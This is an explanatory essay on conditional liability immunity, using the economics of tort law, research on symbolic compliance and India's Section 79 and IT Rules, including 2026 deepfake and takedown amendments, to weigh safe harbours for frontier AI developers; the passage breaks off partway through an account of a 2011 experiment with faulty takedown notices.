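# What India's conditional immunity for platforms suggests about liability protection for AI developers

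## What is conditional immunity, and how can it change what a company does?

Conditional immunity, also called a safe harbour, is protection from legal liability that a company keeps only while it meets stated conditions. India's Parliament included one in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000, for online platforms that carry other people's posts. The US Congress included another in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, for websites whose users upload copyrighted work. Since 2025, American legislators have drafted bills that would offer similar protection to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In each case, the company does something the government wants, and the people it may harm lose some or all of their right to sue. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the company would have done without the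 offer, and on whether it can meet the condition without changing its product.

### Liability and its limits

Liability law determines when a victim can recover losses from whoever caused them (Shavell, 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). Courts apply two main rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the standard courts call due care. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

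Due care can require more than an industry's common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

Product liability falls between the two rules. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a later shift back towards negligence, under which people suing over a bad design must now show that a reasonable alternative existed, and people suing over a failure to warn must show that the warning was inadequate. People harmed by AI systems may also struggle to prove fault,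 because the systems' complexity obscures the facts needed to show negligence.

Immunity removes the claim altogether, so a court dismisses the case without asking how careful the company was. Legislatures also have milder options. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, so the case goes ahead but is harder to win. A damages cap leaves the claim intact and limits the sum. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, capped what the American nuclear industry would pay for a radiological accident at the most insurance it could buy, though Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap does not limit the accident itself. Immunity can also be unconditional. In Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress told US courts not to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post.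 Congress did not require services to answer complaints or take anything down in return, and it excluded only a few categories, such as federal crimes and intellectual property.

The protections vary, and so do the conditions, which may concern precautions before any harm occurs or what a company does once it finds a problem. For example, the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes regimes in which a company can receive a lower penalty or immunity if it uncovers its own violation through an audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it, except in some serious or bad-faith cases.

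### A firm that can choose paperwork

How much immunity changes a firm's behavior depends on the condition attached to it, as a simple model shows. Suppose a firm's product causes $10 million of harm a year to outsiders. Safety work would cost the firm $6 million a year and cut the harm to $2 million. Paperwork, meaning policies, officers and reports that leave the product unchanged, would cost $1 million and not reduce the harm. The firm chooses whichever option costs it least, including any damages it would have to pay.

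Under strict liability, with victims recovering everything they lose, the firm does the safety work because that costs it 8 million (6 million for the work and 2 million in damages), compared with 10 million for doing nothing. If the legislature grants full immunity to any firm that files certain paperwork, the firm spends 1 million on the paperwork and does no safety work, and the victims bear the whole 10 million loss. If the legislature instead grants the same immunity for doing the safety work, the firm does the work and pays 6 million.

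The table shows the firm's yearly cost for each course of action, in millions of dollars. The lower half shows what those costs would be if victims recovered only 30% of their losses.

| Recovery and shield | Do nothing | Paperwork | Safety work | Firm's choice | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery, no shield | 10 | 11 | 8 | Safety work | 0 |
| Full recovery, shield for paperwork | 10 | 1 | 8 | Paperwork | 10 |
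| Full recovery, shield for safety work | 10 | 11 | 6 | Safety work | 2 |
| 30% recovery, no shield | 3 | 4 | 6.6 | Nothing | 7 |
| 30% recovery, shield for paperwork | 3 | 1 | 6.6 | Paperwork | 10 |
| 30% recovery, shield for safety work | 3 | 4 | 6 | Nothing | 7 |

If victims can recover all their losses from the firm, even the well-designed shield does not improve safety, because the firm would do the safety work anyway. The shield only shifts the remaining 2 million of loss from the firm to its victims.

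Negligence law already works like a conditional immunity, which complicates the comparison. A court that reasoned as in the tugboat case would find the firm negligent if it did not spend 6 million to prevent 8 million of harm, but not if it did. The firm would therefore spend the 6 million, as it would under a shield for safety work. A statutory shield adds to negligence law only if it specifies in advance what a court would otherwise decide after the harm, or if its condition differs from due care. If the condition is easier to meet than due care, the public has less protection than under negligence law alone.

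The assumption that victims recover all their losses is optimistic. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed injurers who cannot pay all they owe. For example, if a firm with $100,000 in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1,000 because it cannot lose more than its assets. Other injurers never reach court, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the disappearing defendant problem. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Courts have also traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss, and Shavell notes that a firm that expects always to fall below that threshold has no motive to reduce the risk.

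If victims recover 30% of their losses, doing nothing costs the firm 3 million a year. The firm will therefore refuse immunity that requires 6 million of safety work but accept immunity that requires 1 million of paperwork, leaving victims who used to recover 3 million with nothing. A legislature cannot use immunity to get a firm to spend more on care than it saves in liability.

The same arithmetic gives the range in which a good shield works. If victims recover a share *r* of their losses, doing nothing costs the firm 10*r* million and unshielded safety work costs 6 + 2*r* million. Above 75% recovery, the firm does the work without any shield. Above 60%, it will do the work in exchange for immunity. The shield makes the product safer only between those two figures. At 70%, the firm's bill falls from 7 million to 6 million and the victims' uncompensated loss falls from 3 million to 2 million,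 so both sides gain. The firm will accept the paperwork shield at any recovery rate above 10%. The percentages come from invented numbers, but in general, the more a condition costs to meet, the stronger the liability a firm must face before it will meet that condition in exchange for immunity.

Weaker protection narrows the useful range. Suppose a rebuttable presumption halves what the firm expects to pay after doing the safety work. The firm then accepts the bargain only above about 67% recovery, compared with 60% under full immunity. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this problem when he compares versions of a shield for AI developers. He prefers a full safe harbour against claims over customers' misuse of a model, and expects that a presumption alone might lead some companies to stay out. He also considers a middle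 version, with full protection below some threshold of harm, such as 500 million dollars of property damage, and a presumption or no protection above it. The model of the firm's choice supports his worry about participation. It also suggests a reason to keep some liability above a threshold, since a company immune from every claim has no financial stake in the harm that remains.

An unconditional damages cap discourages the safety work that a liability shield should encourage. If the firm's yearly damages are capped at 4 million, then even if every victim sues and wins, doing nothing costs it at most 4 million, which is less than the safety work costs. Dari-Mattiacci (2004) counts a company with a statutory limit on its liability as judgment proof, along with one that has run out of money, because both take too little precaution.

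If the problem is weak liability, a legislature can strengthen it directly. Shavell shows that a court can restore the incentive by setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer pays. If that chance is 30%, damages for a 10 million harm would be about 33 million. This fails when the firm could not pay that much, so for such cases he considers compulsory insurance, taxes on expected harm and direct regulation. Insurance helps most when the insurer can observe a firm's precautions and set premiums accordingly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours insurance for AI, and treats blanket immunity in exchange for certification as a cruder substitute.

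The model leaves out market pressure. Customers who can see how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and in Shavell's analysis liability is unnecessary when customers are perfectly informed. But this pressure doesn't protect people outside the transaction, such as someone defamed by a post or someone whose bank account a criminal empties with an AI tool, because they weren't choosing between suppliers.

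### Stopping at the line, and removing too much

A firm that has met its condition has no legal reason to go further. A firm that has spent 6 million on the required safety work might be able to cut the remaining harm from 2 million to 0.5 million by spending another 1 million. Under strict liability with full recovery, it would do so, because its total cost would fall from 8 million to 7.5 million. If the original work already shields it from liability, it would not, because its cost would rise from 6 million to 7 million. Shavell proves the equivalent result for negligence, that an injurer takes due care and no more. A static condition is therefore most harmful where the available precautions improve quickly. The firm also has no legal reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, since no one can write them into the standard. And it sells more of the product than it would if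 it paid for the remaining harm, because the price no longer includes that harm.

Conditions that require a company to remove content create the opposite error, over-removal, where the company takes down lawful content to avoid the risk of liability. Suppose a post is worth 100 dollars to its author and readers and earns the platform 1 dollar in advertising. Someone complains about the post, and there is a 5% chance that it is unlawful. If it is, it does 1,000 dollars of damage, which the platform must pay if it keeps the post up. The expected harm is 50 dollars, so the post does more good than harm. But the platform deletes it, because keeping it would earn 1 dollar and risk 50 dollars in expected damages.

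Shavell's account of court error explains part of this. If courts sometimes mistake careful conduct for careless conduct, companies that could be held liable take more care than the law requires. An ordinary manufacturer pays for its extra precautions, which limits how many it takes. A platform takes extra care largely by removing posts it could legally keep, and the loss falls mostly on the people who wrote them. Unless the law lets those people object, or penalises false complaints, the platform has little reason to remove less.

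### Symbolic compliance

The model assumes that the legislature can tell paperwork from work that improves safety, but research on American employers gives reason to doubt that courts can. US law has long rewarded companies for internal compliance structures, meaning conduct codes, training, complaint procedures and the officers who run them. In 1998, for instance, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some claims of harassment by a supervisor. An employer that had been unaware of the harassment could escape liability if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. This defence is close to a safe harbour whose condition is stated in general terms.

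The sociologist Lauren Edelman argues in *Working Law* that civil rights law is so broad and ambiguous that managers play a large part in deciding what it means in practice. Companies adopt policies and offices that signal attention to the law, whether or not these reduce discrimination. Lawyers recommend them to other clients and cite them in court, and judges begin to accept them as evidence that an employer complied. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which companies end up defining what the law requires of them.

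Edelman and four co-authors tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They report in *When organizations rule* (2011) that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over the period. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* to examine who won. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. By their averages, judges deferred to roughly as many structures as they scrutinised. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, and the pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges.

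*Leopold v. Baccarat*, decided in 2000, shows how far a court could defer to an employer's policy. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and promised no protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". A different court had looked more closely at how a company applied its policy in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, decided in 1986. The company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing a rule against nepotism. The judges found that it had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and they ruled for the woman.

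The statistics should be read with some caution. A judge who already favours the employer may cite the policy to justify a decision made on other grounds, so deference may not have caused the result. The study controls for the judge's ideology, the stage of the case and many features of the claimant, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. Most complaints also end before any judge writes an opinion.

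Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that compliance structures work, which makes judges' credulity about them a more serious problem. She argues that a company can easily imitate the outward marks of an effective programme, and that a court examining it after the event can seldom tell the difference. The result is too little deterrence for companies that profit from misconduct and extra cost for conscientious ones, which must buy the same structures in case something goes wrong. In the model, a firm that already spends 6 million on safety work must now pay for the paperwork as well.

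Krawiec's evidence is uneven. On ethics codes she relies most on a study of 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, who could not name specific times the code had changed what they did. She found only three large studies of the full set of structures that US sentencing guidelines recommend for companies, and none detected a deterrent effect. One of the three compared firms' structures with their violations of workplace safety law. The structures had no effect on violations overall, and companies with more of them committed more wilful and repeat violations. The researchers suspected that managers were using the structures as cover. Companies with bad records may also have adopted more structures because regulators had already caught them, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. Krawiec calls the evidence mixed and accepts that many managers use their programmes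 in good faith. Her review does establish that legislators and courts had rewarded these structures for years without good evidence that they prevented misconduct.

Krieger and colleagues cite research from 2006 which found that hiring and promotion goals with timetables raised the numbers of women and minorities in management when the company had to answer to a federal office for them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. All of these measures generate documents, but the effective ones also committed the company to a result that an outsider could check.

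Even without immunity, companies would have an incentive to focus on how their conduct looks in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports this pattern in cyber insurance and expects it in AI. An immunity condition that protected honest investigation could therefore improve on ordinary liability, provided someone outside the company read the findings.

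### Telling paperwork from safety work

Checkbox compliance means meeting the wording of a condition without reducing the harm it was meant to reduce. It produces much of the same evidence as real safety work, such as appointed officers, published policies, training records and regular reports. Spending does not distinguish the two either, since paperwork can be expensive. Four other kinds of evidence distinguish them better.

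1. The harm falls after the condition takes effect, on a measure that the company does not control, and falls further than it does among similar companies outside the condition.
2. The company's decisions change. It delays a release, redesigns a feature or turns away business because of what a check found, and would not have done so otherwise.
3. Someone independent examines whether the precautions work, and companies with inadequate ones lose their protection. A condition that nobody ever fails may mean that everyone complies, or that nobody looks.
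4. Mistakes become visible in both directions. For a takedown rule that means counting the lawful posts a platform removed as well as the unlawful ones it missed, because the total number of removals rises with good enforcement and with over-removal alike.

Falling harm is the best of these where harm is frequent, as with online fraud or harassment, but it is nearly useless for rare disasters. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, which kept up its formal compliance procedures before the 2011 Fukushima accident while overlooking uncomfortable safety problems. Its record of harm before the accident would have looked reassuring. Suppose an industry has a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and real safety work would cut that to 0.2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 98% if the companies do the work and 90% if they only complete the paperwork, so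 a decade without one would barely distinguish the two. A regulator who wanted to know sooner would have to look at the companies' decisions and the independent examinations.

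## What must a platform do to keep its immunity in India?

India's safe harbour took its present form after police arrested the head of an online marketplace. On the evening of 27 November 2004, a student in Kharagpur listed an obscene video clip for sale on Baazee.com, where users sold things to one another. According to Legal Wires' *Case Study* (2020), the site's filter for objectionable listings missed this one, which stayed up until about 10 a.m. on 29 November. Delhi police then arrested Avnish Bajaj, the company's chief executive.

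Bajaj applied to the Delhi High Court for bail. The prosecution argued that the listing's title should have been a warning, and that he should have stopped payments once he knew the sale was illegal. His lawyers replied that the company had acted within 38 hours of learning about the clip, and that the delay fell over a weekend. Sen (2004) granted bail on 21 December in *Avnish Bajaj vs State (N.C.T.) Of Delhi*. The judge noted that nobody could watch the clip on the site itself, and that the evidence so far suggested only that the site had offered it "unwittingly". He also said he expected companies in this position to act "with immediate alacrity".

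Prosecutors also pursued Sharat Babu Digumarti, the company's senior manager for trust and safety, and his case reached the Supreme Court. Nishith Desai Associates' *The Bazee.com Saga Unravelled* explains that the court held that prosecutors could not use the general criminal law of obscenity for material that the Information Technology Act already covered.

The immunity in 2004 was narrow. Business Standard quotes the original Section 79, under which a "network service provider" escaped liability for other people's content if it proved either that it had not known of the offence or that it had "exercised all due diligence to prevent" it. The section covered only liability under the Information Technology Act. The prosecution had also relied on two sections of the Penal Code against Bajaj, so a successful Section 79 defence would not have defeated the whole case.

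Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, traces the 2008 amendment to outrage in the Indian media over the prosecution. An expert committee had proposed a new Section 79 in August 2005, modelled on the European Union's E-Commerce Directive. A parliamentary committee later rejected a suggestion to drop the due-diligence requirement and let platforms regulate themselves. The lower house passed *The Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2008* (Parliament of India, 2008) in December 2008, and the new section came into force in October 2009.

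The amendment widened the immunity to cover liability under any law. It also changed the due diligence requirement. The original text required a provider to show diligence in preventing the offence, and a court would have judged that diligence afterwards, much as it judges negligence. Since 2009, a platform has instead had to show diligence in carrying out its duties under the Act and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes. Almost all the conditions platforms now face come from those guidelines.

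### Section 79, clause by clause

The protection applies to intermediaries, meaning services that store or transmit information for others. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples.

Under the general rule in subsection (1), an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available, "notwithstanding anything contained in any law". The full text, in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, makes this rule subject to two further subsections. It also limits "third party information" to material that a company handles as an intermediary, so a platform gets no immunity for what it publishes itself.

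Subsection (2) sets two requirements for immunity. The first limits the company's role, and the company can meet it under either clause (a) or clause (b). Clause (a) covers a company that only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information. Clause (b) covers a company that does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. The second requirement, in clause (c), is that the company must exercise due diligence and follow the government's guidelines, whichever of the first two clauses it meets.

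The role requirement was written for something like a telephone exchange. It fits a modern platform less well, because a social network's software ranks posts and recommends them to particular people, and a court might regard that as selecting the receiver. SpicyIP's *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026) cites *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj*, a 2018 case about an online marketplace, in which a Delhi judge held that a platform remains an intermediary only while it acts as a passive transmitter. The article stresses that courts decide whether a platform is an intermediary, because the Act itself defines the term.

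Read literally, the role requirement would also penalise moderation, since a platform that deletes some posts is selecting what it carries. The government has addressed this since 2011 by including assurances in its rules that certain removals do not count against a platform. The February 2026 version extends the assurance to removals that a platform makes after its own automated tools find a violation.

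Under subsection (3), a company can lose the protection in two ways. Clause (a) applies if it conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act. Clause (b) applies if it has actual knowledge, or the government notifies it, that someone is using material to commit an unlawful act, and it fails to remove that material "expeditiously" and without spoiling the evidence. Parliament did not define actual knowledge, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) to a court order or a government notification.

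Clause (b) does not itself require a platform to delete anything. A platform that believes a post is lawful can leave it up and defend it in court, but without immunity for that post. (A separate provision, Section 69A, lets the government order a platform to block content.) SpicyIP cites a 2016 ruling in which the Delhi High Court called Section 79 an "affirmative defence", meaning one that a company raises after it is sued or prosecuted. Officials do not grant the protection in advance, so a platform learns for certain whether it met the conditions only when a judge examines its conduct in a particular case.

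### The 2011 Rules

The government issued its first full set of guidelines on 11 April 2011. They required every intermediary to publish terms of use banning a long list of content, including anything "grossly harmful", "blasphemous" or "disparaging". Dara points out that some of these words had no definition in the guidelines or in any Indian statute, so platforms had to ban speech that the law did not forbid.

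A platform had 36 hours to act once it knew of such material or an affected person complained about it in writing. It had to keep the removed material and related records for at least 90 days and help investigators who had lawful authority. It also had to name an employee on its website as grievance officer, who received complaints and had a month to resolve each one.

Dara noted that the Act made immunity depend on a platform acting once it had actual knowledge or a government notice, whereas under the ministry's rules a complaint from any affected person was enough to trigger the deadline for removal. The person who had posted the material had no right to a hearing before or after the removal. Compliance with the administrative requirements was also patchy. When Dara contacted a prominent search engine in 2011, it had neither appointed a grievance officer nor changed its terms as the rules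 required.

### The 2021 Rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replaced the 2011 Rules on 25 February 2021 with the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, usually called the IT Rules. It has amended them four times, in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026.

Rule 3 applies to every intermediary, whatever its size. The platform must publish its terms, privacy policy and user agreement, and remind users of them regularly. Under the 2011 Rules it only had to tell users what they could not post, but later amendments also require it to make reasonable efforts to stop them from posting such material. It must keep removed material for 180 days, twice as long as before, and give authorised agencies information within 72 hours of a lawful order.

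A platform must also appoint a grievance officer, who must acknowledge each complaint within 24 hours. In 2021 the officer had 15 days to resolve it. The platform had 24 hours to take down a post if a person complained that it showed them nude, partly nude or in a sexual act, or impersonated them. It had 36 hours if a court or the government told it that material was unlawful. The October 2022 amendment added a 72-hour limit for most other requests to remove prohibited content, except complaints about intellectual property.

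The October 2025 amendment covered the officials who send takedown notices. Digital India, a government programme, announced that the new wording would make removals more "transparent, proportionate and accountable" from 15 November 2025. Only senior officials can now send a notice, and each notice must state its legal basis and identify the material. Police senders must be at least a Deputy Inspector General. Both central and state governments can send notices. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) quotes the government's fact-checking unit as saying that states sent about 82% of the web addresses that platforms received for takedown between March and July 2026.

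Rule 4 adds duties for significant social media intermediaries, which are social media services with more than five million registered users in India. MeitY can also impose these duties on a smaller service if it sees a material risk to national security or public order.

Each of these large platforms must appoint three people who live in India. A chief compliance officer, who must be a senior employee, answers for the company's compliance with the Act and the rules. A nodal contact person deals with the police at any hour, and a resident grievance officer handles complaints. The compliance officer can be personally liable in proceedings over users' content for failing to ensure that the company exercises due diligence. Parliament had widened the safe harbour after police arrested a chief executive over a user's listing, but twelve years later MeitY required every large platform to name in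 advance an executive whom prosecutors could pursue.

A large platform must also publish a monthly report on the complaints it received, what it did about them, and how many items it removed after finding them with automated tools. It does not have to report how many harmful posts it missed or how many lawful ones it removed by mistake.

In 2021, India required large platforms only to "endeavour" to use automated tools to detect depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as exact copies of material they had already removed after a court order or government notice. Large platforms must keep these tools proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy, put them under human oversight, and conduct their own periodic reviews of the tools' accuracy and fairness.

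Large services that mainly carry private messages must identify the first sender of a message if a court or competent authority orders it. If the message came from abroad, they must identify the first sender within India. The order must relate to a serious matter, such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse, and investigators cannot use it where a less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to disclose what the message contained, but it must have a way to link messages to their senders before it receives an order.

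Some of the duties protect the people who post. When a large platform removes something on its own initiative, it must tell the user why and give them a chance to dispute the decision. SpicyIP points to a gap for posts removed after an official notice, because the rule requires the authorities to inform the platform but not the author.

### The penalty for a breach, and the appeal committees

Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses its immunity under Section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any law that its conduct has broken. PTI's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026) reports that the government warned in August 2026 that intermediaries that do not meet their obligations "lose their exemption".

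A platform that loses immunity can be held liable only if a claimant or prosecutor shows that it committed an offence or a civil wrong, such as defamation. For many harmful posts, no law would make the platform responsible even without immunity. Losing immunity therefore matters most where the legal case against the platform is otherwise strong.

Rule 7 is also broader than the statute it enforces. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform that ignores a notice loses protection for the material in that notice. The text of Rule 7 does not limit the loss to posts connected with the breach or to the period the breach lasted. On that wording, a platform that publishes its monthly report late forfeits the same protection as one that ignores reports of child abuse, so the rule gives platforms no legal reason to address serious failures first. A court might well read a limit into the rule, perhaps by asking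 whether the breach was connected to the harm.

The October 2022 amendment let users appeal the decisions of platforms' grievance officers. The central government appoints Grievance Appellate Committees, each made up of a chairperson and two other members. One of the three is an official and two are independent. Anyone dissatisfied with a grievance officer's decision, or who never received one, can appeal within 30 days, and the committee tries to decide within another 30. The platform must carry out the committee's order and publish a report showing that it has. In principle, the committees can correct mistakes by ordering a platform to remove a post or to restore one. However, they review grievance officers' decisions, and government takedown notices do not go through a grievance officer.

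### The February 2026 rules on AI-generated content

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) appeared in the official gazette on 10 February 2026 and took effect on 20 February. The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which means images, audio or video created or altered by computer so that they seem authentic, and that show a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for real. This includes a realistic fake video of a politician, but not an AI-written article, because the definition leaves out text, or an obvious cartoon, which is not realistic enough. MeitY also exempted the ordinary preparation of documents and training materials, and routine editing such as colour correction, compression and translation, provided that the editing does not change the meaning.

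The new duties fall on any intermediary whose service can be used to make or share such material. They cover social networks as well as image generators, although whether a chatbot's developer counts as an intermediary is a separate question. Intermediaries must treat unlawful material of this kind differently from the rest.

A platform must deploy "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" that stop users from making or sharing unlawful material. MeitY lists four kinds in particular: child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other obscene or privacy-invading content; false documents or electronic records; material about obtaining or making explosives and weapons; and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

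All other content that meets the definition needs a prominent label, or a spoken disclosure at the start if it is audio. The service must also embed permanent metadata, to the extent technically feasible, with a unique identifier for the tool that made the content. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata. Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026) reports that an earlier draft required the label to cover 10% of an image's area or of a recording's length, which would have been easy to check. MeitY's final text requires only that the label be prominent.

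Before a post appears, large platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" content that breaks these rules has failed to exercise due diligence, and Rule 7 then applies.

The amendment reached well beyond AI. MeitY removed the word "endeavour" from the rule on automated detection, so that large platforms must now deploy the tools and can no longer satisfy the rule by trying to. Platforms must remind users of their terms at least every three months, where once a year used to be enough. And MeitY shortened every main deadline, for content of all kinds:

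| What starts the clock | Limit before 20 February 2026 | Limit since |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, by or for the person shown | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit was not in the draft MeitY published for comment in October 2025. TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours* reports that it first appeared in the final version, ten days before companies had to comply.

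Baazee's lawyers told the court that the company had needed 38 hours to remove the listing because of the weekend. If the people in the clip complained today, the site would have two hours. These short deadlines apply to every intermediary, including new companies with few staff, and SpicyIP argues that they will keep out competitors that cannot afford to review complaints around the clock.

### Whether the short deadlines were binding in August 2026

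Six months later, Indian newspapers reported the same deadlines but disagreed about whether they were already binding. On 6 August, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described them as draft amendments that MeitY had released for consultation, and said the existing limit was 36 hours. The next day, Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) treated them as binding and dated them to 10 February.

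The gazette confirms the second account. The February notification cut the thirty-six-hour deadline to three hours and the twenty-four-hour deadline to two, effective from 20 February 2026. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected two references to criminal statutes and did not change the deadlines. The shorter deadlines had therefore been binding for more than five months when the newspapers described them as new or proposed.

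The confusion seems to have begun with a ministerial statement. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, described the limits in the lower house of Parliament on 6 August. MeitY issued similar press releases on 22 July and 6 August, and SpicyIP observes that many of the resulting stories did not link to the amendment. The Express's headline also confined the three-hour limit to AI-generated content, when it applies to any material that a court or the government identifies as unlawful. SpicyIP mentions a March 2026 report that officials were considering a one-hour limit, but the government still gave the limit as three hours on 20 August.

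### What each condition demands

The table sorts the conditions after the February 2026 amendment by what a platform must produce to meet them. "Large platforms" are significant social media intermediaries, and "AI services" are those whose tools can make or share synthetic content. The table leaves out the special rules for online games and news publishers, and the requirement of a passive role, which determines who can claim the immunity.

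| What it demands | Condition | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Publish terms of use, a privacy policy and a user agreement | All |
| A document | Remind users of the rules and penalties every three months | All |
| A document | Warn users about penalties for unlawful synthetic content | AI services |
| A document | Keep removed material and its records for 180 days | All |
| A document | Report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team | All |
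| A document | Publish a monthly compliance report | Large platforms |
| A document | Publish a physical address in India | Large platforms |
| A document | Identify paid content as paid | Large platforms |
| An appointment | Appoint a grievance officer | All |
| An appointment | Appoint a compliance officer, a police contact and a grievance officer who live in India | Large platforms |
| A response to a request | Remove material within three hours of a court order or government notice | All |
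| A response to a request | Remove intimate or impersonating material within two hours of a complaint | All |
| A response to a request | Resolve other complaints within 36 hours or seven days | All |
| A response to a request | Carry out the orders of the appeal committees | All |
| A response to a request | Give agencies information within 72 hours of a lawful order | All |
| A response to a request | Identify a message's first sender when ordered to | Large messaging services |
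| A response to a request | Hear users who dispute a removal the platform chose to make | Large platforms |
| A response to a request | Verify the accounts of users who ask for it | Large platforms |
| A reduction in harm | Take no part in the unlawful act | All |
| A reduction in harm | Make reasonable efforts to stop users posting prohibited content | All |
| A reduction in harm | Take reasonable measures to secure computer systems | All |
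| A reduction in harm | Respect users' constitutional rights, including free speech | All |
| A reduction in harm | Deploy tools that find rape and child abuse material and copies of removed content | Large platforms |
| A reduction in harm | Deploy measures that block unlawful synthetic content | AI services |
| A reduction in harm | Label other synthetic content and embed metadata | AI services |
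| A reduction in harm | Ask users whether a post is synthetic, and check the answer | Large platforms |

Some of these placements are debatable. A label is a kind of document, but it is in the last group because it changes what the viewer sees and might prevent deception. Preserving records could help an investigator catch an offender, though the duty only requires the platform to store files.

The last group is also weaker than its name suggests. Its conditions require a platform to use tools, make efforts or avoid certain conduct, but none requires the harm to fall or anyone to measure whether it has. A large platform whose filter misses most abuse material can still argue that the filter was "appropriate", because the rules set no numerical standard and provide for no outside examiner to check that claim. If Edelman's findings about American employers carry over, the platforms' own common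 practice will come to determine what counts as "appropriate".

The duties to publish documents and appoint officers are more exact. An official can check in a few minutes whether a platform has published its report or hired its compliance officer, and under Rule 7 either failure is enough to lose the immunity. A company has good reason to spend its compliance budget on these duties first, because they are cheap to meet and a breach is easy to prove.

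The takedown deadlines are just as easy to check, since notices and removals are timestamped. Someone whose former partner has posted an intimate video benefits a great deal if it comes down within two hours instead of a day. But a platform also meets the deadline when it deletes a lawful post that an official dislikes, so the value of these conditions depends on who sends the requests and how often those requests are justified.

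## Did India's takedown condition remove the right content?

In 2011 Rishabh Dara, a Google Policy Fellow at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, tested how platforms responded to plainly unjustified takedown requests. He sent deliberately flawed notices under the 2011 Rules to seven prominent companies. Six removed the content he had complained about, and at least three of those also removed other content.

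### Seven faulty notices

Dara sent one notice to a search engine. He searched for "online gambling" and demanded that the company remove three of the results, citing two gambling statutes and the Rules' ban on content "relating or encouraging money laundering or gambling". He gave only the addresses of the three homepages, although the search engine had indexed more than 2,000 pages on each site. He did not identify any offending page or describe any injury. The Rules let only an "affected person" complain, so he argued that gambling is a crime against society and therefore affected him.

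The company's lawyers replied after 120 hours, when the limit was 36. They argued that the Rules exempted search engines because search results are automatic and temporary. The company removed the three links anyway, along with every other page of the three sites. Two of the sites offered gambling, which may have been illegal, but they also had separate sections for games of skill such as chess, with no prize money. The third offered no gambling and published papers on the mathematics of gambling games. Dara wrote to all three sites, and only one answered. It had heard nothing from the search engine before or after the removal, and asked whether Indian law gave it any way to get its pages restored.

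He sent nearly the same notice to a second search engine and to a web portal. The search engine's American office deleted his email unread, and its Indian office replied that it did not run the service. The links disappeared seven days later. The portal rejected the notice because he had not shown that he was affected, but the links disappeared from its results too.

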